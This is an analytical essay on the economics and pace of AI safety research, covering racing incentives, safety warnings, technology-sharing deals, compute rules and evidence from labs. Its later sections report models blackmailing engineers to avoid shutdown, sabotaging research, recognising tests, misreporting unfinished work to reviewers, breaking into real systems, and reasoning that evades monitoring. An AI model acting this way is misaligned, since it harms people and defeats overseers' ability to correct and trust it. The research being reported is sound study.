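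Tsoy finds a similar split in a model of ordinary AI failures, where one company provides a language model to several competing businesses. Each business can add safety training that benefits only itself, and competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The provider's safety training benefits every business, but the fees it negotiates capture only part of that benefit, so it may invest too little. In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum safety standard raises safety investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

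For catastrophic risks, customers are less likely to reward extra safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who buy nothing from the lab. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, argues in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that defensive investments pay the investor too little because some of the benefit goes to rivals and future generations. Competition for speed further weakens the incentive to invest in safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how a company that cuts safety spending to move faster pushes its rivals down the ranking, which gives them a reason to cut their own.

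One remedy is joint research, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. In the example, the labs would also have to agree on how much to spend, because sharing alone leaves them at 2 percent in the top row.

An insurer that covered both labs would have a reason to pay for the missing research, because it would bear both losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists safety research among the tools insurers can use, but predicts that they will guarantee a minimum level of safety rather than the best one. In the paper, though not in the example, a firm that is more likely to go bankrupt from weak profits than from an accident tends to take too little care, whereas a firm that mainly fears liability may take more care than is efficient.

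### Warnings that reveal progress

A safety finding can also reveal how advanced a lab is. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and started a project to help defenders fix them. Rivals could also learn from the announcement that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this case to introduce a model of the problem, but notes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed a rival's plans.

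In the model, a lab that finds proof of a danger can warn the public or stay silent. A warning lets defenders reduce the danger. But advanced labs find dangers more often, so a rival that hears a warning may conclude that the lab is ahead and work faster to catch up. An advanced lab has more to lose from this, so it stays silent more often than a less advanced one.

The next table applies Ding's formulas to an invented case. Advanced labs make 60 percent of the dangerous findings. A rival gains from speeding up only if the chance that the lab is advanced is at least 50 percent. A faster rival lowers an advanced lab's payoff by 4 and a less advanced lab's by 1. Preparing a warning lowers a lab's payoff by an amount equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20.

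| | Reward for warning: 5 | Reward for warning: 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that warn | 15% | 24% |
| Less advanced labs that warn | 22.5% | 36% |
| Share of warnings that come from advanced labs | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a warning makes the rival speed up | 50% | 80% |
| Dangerous findings that make the rival speed up | 9% | 23% |

A subsidy that raises the reward leads to more warnings, but also makes each warning more likely to speed up the rival. The share of warnings from advanced labs does not change. If that share rose above 50 percent, the rival would always speed up, and advanced labs would again stop issuing warnings. Counting the warnings and checking who sent them would therefore not reveal the faster race.

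If a lab's only reward for warning is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings still lower the total risk, because it would not issue one that it expected to raise that chance. A subsidy removes this guarantee, because a lab may then warn for the money. Ding finds that a limited subsidy can reduce the risk of an accident, but only if the lab has little to lose from one. A confidential channel for some warnings can also make the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning.

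These results assume that the rival can still catch up. If the lab's lead were too large, news of its progress would discourage the rival instead.

### If every lab published its capability findings

A warning gives rivals a hint about a lab's progress. Gan considers the opposite extreme, in which every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. The labs then share one frontier, so none can get ahead, and speed no longer affects who wins the prize.

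Publication also changes how much of the danger each lab takes into account. Suppose there are three labs. Without publication, a lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving sooner, but its research causes only a third of the industry's hazard. With publication, the labs' research is pooled. If one lab does a little more, it brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had done so, and adds a third as much hazard. Each lab therefore weighs the benefit against the danger in the same proportion as the whole industry would.

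Labs therefore have the same low threshold for accepting delay as they would under a common rule, and in the baseline the takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18.

Gan gives three limits to this result:

- **Release lags.** A lab that publishes late keeps a head start in the meantime. With Gan's numbers, arriving six months before two level rivals would raise a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 44 percent.
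- **Private research.** Labs again have a reason to race if they keep some research outside the shared frontier.
- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings also reach labs in other countries, which the model leaves out.

Each lab would gain by holding something back, so a publication rule would need enforcement. The model also defines catastrophe as a loss of human control, which leaves out the harm that criminals or terrorists might do with published methods. Helping foreign rivals is not always harmful, though. Stafford and colleagues found that the danger shared by bitter enemies can fall when the one behind catches up.

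### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could also share only some of its technology and ask for something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model such a deal between two states. They compare it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy and agree not to build weapons. Only nine of the about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so, although military alliances and other factors also contributed to this.

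In the model, two states each have a stock of AI knowledge. In every period, each state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause a failure that harms both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss.

Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the other state one unit of older knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The trailing state gives up its chance of winning, but it gets useful technology without paying for research. Both states also suffer fewer failures, because only one of them experiments and the technology it shares has already been tested.

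Regular cash payments might not work as well as sharing technology. Once the leader was far enough ahead, the other state could no longer threaten to race, so the leader would stop paying. The other state would expect this and refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the other state close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

In one example, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead.

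| Leader's advantage | State behind | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Prefers to race, because it might win | Accepts the deal | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Accepts | Accepts | Deal |
| 3 or more discoveries | Accepts | Stops sharing, because it will probably win anyway | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when the stakes of winning are high and ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that the lagging state would keep doing research however far behind it was. High stakes can help because they make the leader more afraid of losing to a close rival. If ordinary advances are worth less, a very large gap prevents a race, because either the lagging state gives up or the leader shares technology to avoid the lagging state's failures.

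Yotov and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible result in a different model, where a developed country decides whether to let technology reach a developing country that might use it for weapons. The developed country is more likely to block the transfer when the initial gap between the two is larger. If both models are right, a leader should offer a deal before its lead gets too large.

Stafford and Trager's model includes stocks of knowledge but no safety research. Each state's chance of causing a failure is the same however much it knows, so the deal reduces danger only by reducing the number of experimenters. They suggest the deal would also ease the pressure to neglect safety, but they do not model this. Their draft of *The IAEA Solution* is labelled "preliminary", and the Centre for the Governance of AI lists no journal version. The exact gap of two discoveries matters less than the reason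 for it, which is that both states must have something to fear from a race.

### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

Even a lab with no rivals has to consider whether its safety research will also make its models more capable. Gan studies a regulator who must fix how one lab divides its compute before knowing how safety research works. The regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long capabilities are delayed. In three of the 13 possibilities Gan considers, a unit of compute used for safety also advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit used for capabilities.

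In one case, the regulator's best fixed plan gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. The spillover from safety research makes capability research about 2 percent faster, which raises the chance of catastrophe only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. But a regulator who had known about the spillover could have lowered the chance to 53.2 percent. Customers get better models sooner and so lose less service, which would have let the regulator give more compute to safety research.

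In the ten possibilities without this side effect, the fixed plan is never more than 0.3 percentage points worse than the best plan of the same type. A regulator would therefore gain more from learning whether safety work advances capabilities than from learning how productive it is. But the one-fifth is an assumption, and the model doesn't include rival labs. Competing labs might choose safety projects that improve their products and neglect others that would protect people more.

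Gan's baseline also gives a rough test of whether a single project lowers risk. At the start of the takeoff, findings worth a month of ordinary safety research reduce the cumulative hazard by about 0.11, while shortening the takeoff by a month increases it by about 0.08. A project with such findings therefore lowers risk if it shortens the takeoff by less than about 1.4 months.

### The dispute over human feedback

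The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. It can make a model less toxic and less likely to give unqualified advice, two of the uses Tsoy lists.

It also made models much more useful. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT later that year.

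Critics argue that RLHF helped turn language models into popular products, which attracted investment and intensified the race. They also doubt that RLHF will remain an effective safeguard. A model that learns to win approval may learn to hide its mistakes from people who cannot check its work, and this problem gets worse as models get more capable.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defended the research in 2023, arguing that it did little to speed up AI because the method was so simple that companies would soon have used it or something similar anyway. He also argued that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study how to supervise systems whose work people cannot check. And if nobody had used RLHF, he said, companies might later have discovered all at once how much their models could do.

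The first of these arguments also weakens the case for RLHF. If companies would soon have developed it anyway, safety researchers gained only a little time by developing it first. The stronger defence is that they used this time to make progress on harder problems. If RLHF brought dangerous AI forward by six months, it reduced risk only if researchers learned more from it than they would have from six months of ordinary safety research. Nobody has measured either side of that comparison.

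### Capability work that helps safety research

Spillovers also run from capabilities to safety. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found flaws that defenders could fix, and stronger models may help with alignment research too. The benefit depends partly on timing. In one of Gan's versions, safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff, but the lab learns less at the start, so it ends up with the same total knowledge. The chance of catastrophe at full speed rises from 75 to 78 percent because knowledge that arrives later protects less of the takeoff.

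Going faster to get a stronger model is justified only if the model makes safety research productive enough to make up for the lost time. Suppose a lab has 12 months before it builds a dangerous system. It could get a stronger model to help with safety research now, but would then have only 11 months left. The model would have to make the research at least 9 percent more productive to make up for the lost month. If the lab had only four months left, losing one would require a gain of at least 33 percent.

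The benefit also depends on who can use the stronger model. If a lab keeps it for internal use, its own safety team may learn faster while researchers elsewhere have less time and no better tools.

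## How fast safety knowledge must grow, and what is known about its pace

A government might promise both a risk ceiling, which caps the hazard rate from advanced AI, and a development deadline, so that its country's labs do not fall too far behind a foreign rival. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how fast safety research produces knowledge. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates the minimum speed needed to keep both in the 18-month AI takeoff.

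Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent a month in total. At full speed, the companies would exceed this ceiling after 13 months. As in Gan's allocation model, the deadline allows a delay of at most 12 months, so the takeoff may last up to 30 months.

### The minimum speed

The calculation considers only the final model, which is the most dangerous, and only its state hazard.

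- Without any safety knowledge, that hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
- Cutting it by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings, or 4.05 units of knowledge.
- With all its compute on safety research, a lab learns 2.74 times as fast as usual, or 0.236 units a month. Each halving then takes 2.9 months, and all 5.8 take 17.2 months.
- The lab has 30 months, so safety research could be somewhat less productive than Gan's fitted value. But if its productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57 of that value, no policy can keep both promises.

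In general,

minimum productivity = ln(h/c) / [σ × y × (T + L)]

where h is the final model's state hazard without safety knowledge, c is the ceiling, σ is the fitted safety yield and y is the learning multiplier. T is the length of the takeoff at full speed, and L is the delay that the deadline allows. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| | Learning time needed at fitted productivity | Time allowed | Minimum productivity |
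|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 17.2 months | 30 months | 0.57 |
| Ceiling of 1% a month per company | 19.3 | 30 | 0.64 |
| No delay allowed | 17.2 | 18 | 0.95 |
| Two years of delay allowed | 17.2 | 42 | 0.41 |
| Full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, same ceiling | 10.5 | 30 | 0.35 |
| Safety keeps its usual 5% of compute | 47 | 30 | 1.57 |

A much stricter ceiling adds only two months, because each halving of the hazard takes the same amount of research. If each halving took more research than the last, as the evidence on ideas in other fields suggests, the minimum would be higher.

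### Learning first, then developing

A lab that spends all its compute on safety meets the minimum but never develops anything, so Gan proposes a practical policy called "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance capability, while its total compute quadruples. It can then follow the path of a full-speed lab exactly one year late, using an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. The other seven eighths stay in safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

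This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value, which is 21 percent above the minimum. Most of the gap comes from transition hazard, which the minimum leaves out. When the lab develops at full pace, transition hazard is as large as state hazard, so the lab needs one more halving, or 4.74 units of knowledge in total. The rest of the gap comes from the compute used for development. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not settle whether any policy would work.

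At a productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. It is this low because the hazard under this policy reaches the ceiling only at the very end. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance would be 77 percent.

A regulator that knows safety research is more productive can choose a cheaper version.

| What happens to compute | Lowest productivity that works | Chance of catastrophe at fitted productivity | Customer services lost over five years | Over two years |
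|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% to safety and 39% to customers | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |
| 12 months of learning, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |

Good evidence about productivity would be valuable in itself. If a regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, customers would lose 4.1 percent of five years of services instead of 13 percent.

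The policy in the first row has a practical weakness, because it relies on someone paying for the lab's compute to grow fourfold in a year when the lab has no customers. Gan acknowledges that compute in the model grows regardless of the rule.

Learn-then-replay also depends on early knowledge still working on later models. If half of that knowledge is lost by the end of the takeoff, the policy needs 2.2 times the minimum productivity instead of 1.21 times. Gan cautions that the minimum is too low in this case, so some of the gap may not be real.

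If the regulator is wrong about how productive safety research is, the error affects the schedule under a strict ceiling. A lab that slows down only as much as the ceiling requires would finish 12 months late at the fitted productivity, 25 months late at half of it and 52 months late at a quarter. Under fixed shares of compute, the error affects safety instead. For example, a rule that gives safety research 25 percent of compute and capability research 7.7 percent delays the takeoff by 12 months however productive safety research is. If that research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer with dangerous models.

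### A speed limit that adapts

Regulators may also know little about the companies they regulate. In *Technology Speed Limits*, a firm can have private evidence about how dangerous its technology is, and it may care less than society does about the harm or gain more from success. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may expand the technology in each period and adjusts later caps as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the caps by working out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own evidence.

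Suppose a regulator lets a firm serve one million users this year, and ten million next year if no serious problem appears. The firm privately discovers a fault and stops at 200,000 users. Since the firm worries less about harm than society does, society would also want to stop if it had the same evidence. Stopping early because of private evidence can therefore only improve on the regulator's plan.

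*Technology Speed Limits* proves that no other rule has a better worst case than this rule across all the ways such a firm might learn and all the preferences it might have. When there are finitely many levels of technology, every other rule with the same worst-case guarantee could give a regulator reason to abandon it halfway. A tax on expansion, by contrast, may stop being the best choice once the regulator learns more.

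In an extension of the model, a dangerous technology can become safe over time, for instance because researchers find a remedy. The regulator has to know how quickly this tends to happen to set the caps. The guarantee covers mistakes about the firm but not about this rate, so a regulator that was too optimistic about safety research would raise the caps too soon.

### What labs put into safety research

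Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, so the available evidence is indirect. Effort is the easiest thing to measure. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public be able to see how labs divide their compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute during one week in July.

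In Gan's baseline, safety gets about 9 percent of research compute (5 percent of total compute, against 50 percent for capability research). With Gan's learning multiplier, a drop from 9 to 6 percent would slow learning by about a tenth, so the baseline is fairly close on this point. Both figures are well below the third of research budgets that a group of leading AI researchers called for in 2024, a recommendation Gan cites in the paper on compute allocation. Data from a single week at one company can't show the trend, and safety research is hard to separate from capability research.

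Staffing figures are less complete. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on one branch of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Neither figure gives a growth rate, which is what matters in Aschenbrenner's model. Much security work is also a flow that doesn't add to the stock of safety knowledge.

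AI systems may soon do much of this research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which its model Claude worked alone on ten kinds of failure, such as deception and violations of privacy. For each, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained other models. For all ten, it found fixes that improved scores on public tests without making the models less capable.

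If results like this hold up, safety knowledge could grow much faster than we would predict from the number of human researchers. But Claude was working to improve scores on known failures, and progress on failures that nobody has a test for could be much slower. Anthropic says the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging" to measure.

Comparing forecasts with actual completion dates is another way to check pace. In February 2026, Anthropic set a target of 1 January 2027 for building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as 6 October, so the work took about 72 percent of the expected time. This is one goal, chosen by the company, and it concerns misuse by people, whereas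 Gan's hazard is a loss of control over AI.

### Training that carries over

Experiments can show whether a safety method works outside the situations its inventors had in mind. The most detailed recent example is *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). It studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, in ways such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of trials across three such tests. The researchers then gave it different kinds of extra training, with the amount measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

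| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Good advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. The advice differed greatly from the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. Yet it worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas that resembled the test, and the resulting model did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave),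 the rate was 19 percent.

In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a test with smaller models, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

These findings resemble additions to a stock of knowledge, because once researchers know that explaining reasons works better than showing good behaviour, they can use this for later models. Anthropic has applied the methods to every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that they have no systematic evidence on how well the methods work as models get more capable.

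It would also be a mistake to convert the results into Gan's units, because a test score can improve greatly while the hazard hardly changes. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test could lower the test score without reducing misbehaviour on other assessments. If the results were converted, a fall from 22 to 1 percent would count as 3.1 units of knowledge, which is three years of ordinary research in Gan's scenario and three quarters of what the final model needs to meet the ceiling.

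### Falling rates of misbehaviour

Comparisons between generations of models have the same weakness. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of trials in one test, whereas every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a rate of zero. Some of this improvement is probably real, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how such figures can mislead.

Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test. The model's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5, according to Kutasov and colleagues. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5 had also become much better at noticing tests. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. To audit the model before release, an Anthropic team altered its internal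 activity to counteract this awareness, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Evidence from everyday use is less reassuring than the test scores. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that write up their work so persuasively that a reviewer believes they have finished a task when they have not. This occasionally fooled even reviewers who had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. These are one researcher's observations and don't measure how often this happens, but they come from ordinary work, which gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

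Developers can also know about a problem without being protected against it. In the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in reports on earlier models. In Gan's model, discovering a fault adds to the stock of safety knowledge only once it leads to something that lowers the hazard.

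### Whether safety knowledge lasts

Research on durability has produced mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests a method much like the one in *Alignment Pretraining*, using documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. Documents about bad behaviour made the model less aligned in situations like those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour.

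Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of their documents lasted, so the two results seem to conflict. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, and any of these could explain the difference. Either way, a method that works well in one lab may add little to the knowledge that other labs can use.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes on behalf of an Anthropic research team that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a summary of the team's experience, not a measurement. It is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which showed that carefully chosen data can produce good generalization, but it suggests that such success is not yet typical.

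Lindsey also says that checking a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable, which is a real example of safety knowledge losing value. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. The example supports Gan's version with knowledge loss, but it does not show whether the loss over a whole takeoff would be a tenth or nine tenths.

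The loss might also come suddenly. The essay *Returning to ARC* argues that methods for preventing malicious behaviour will probably stop working once people can no longer recognise such behaviour even when somebody points it out. Nobody knows at what capability level this will happen, and many methods may fail at about the same point. If so, a long record of success with weaker models would give little warning. Simultaneous failure would also undermine the exponential formula for hazard, which fits best when some layers of protection keep working after others fail.

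Researchers could roughly estimate how quickly safety knowledge becomes outdated by applying safety methods unchanged to several generations of models. They would measure the share of the benefit that remains in each generation, using tests that the models do not recognise.

### How much time actual delays provide

Labs have begun to slow down voluntarily, though not by much. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The main reasons were to improve alignment and to better secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the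 delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. Much of the work towards stronger models continued because Anthropic did not stop its other research.

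Lifland expects more from a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days at first. The table combines Gan's fitted yield with Lifland's estimates of how much each measure would delay the end of the takeoff. For the six-week delay, it uses the estimate for dangerous capabilities in general.

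| Measure | Delay | Safety knowledge added at the usual pace | Reduction in the final system's hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | less than 0.01 units | less than 1% |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 4 weeks | 0.08 | 8% |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 3.5–5 months | 0.30–0.43 | 26–35% |
| Gan's 12-month pause | 12 months | 1.03 | 64% |

At full speed, the labs would finish with 1.55 units of knowledge, 2.5 short of the minimum for the ceiling. None of these measures closes that gap unless labs also put much more effort into safety research.

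The first row may understate what Anthropic gained. If its researchers used the six weeks to finish safety work that the next model would otherwise have lacked, a forecast of when capabilities arrive would not capture the benefit. Six full weeks of extra learning at the usual pace would remove about 11 percent of later hazard, which is still small but much more than 1 percent.

The argument about weeks reflects a larger disagreement about how productive safety research is. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks that very low risk would take many years of slower development, and that because this is longer than the US lead over China, it would probably require an international agreement. Gan's formula is compatible with either view, depending on the productivity assumed. If a lab put all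 its compute into safety research, it would need 17 months to meet the ceiling at the fitted productivity, but almost six years at a quarter of it. No evidence from the spending figures or training experiments is yet enough to determine which case is right.
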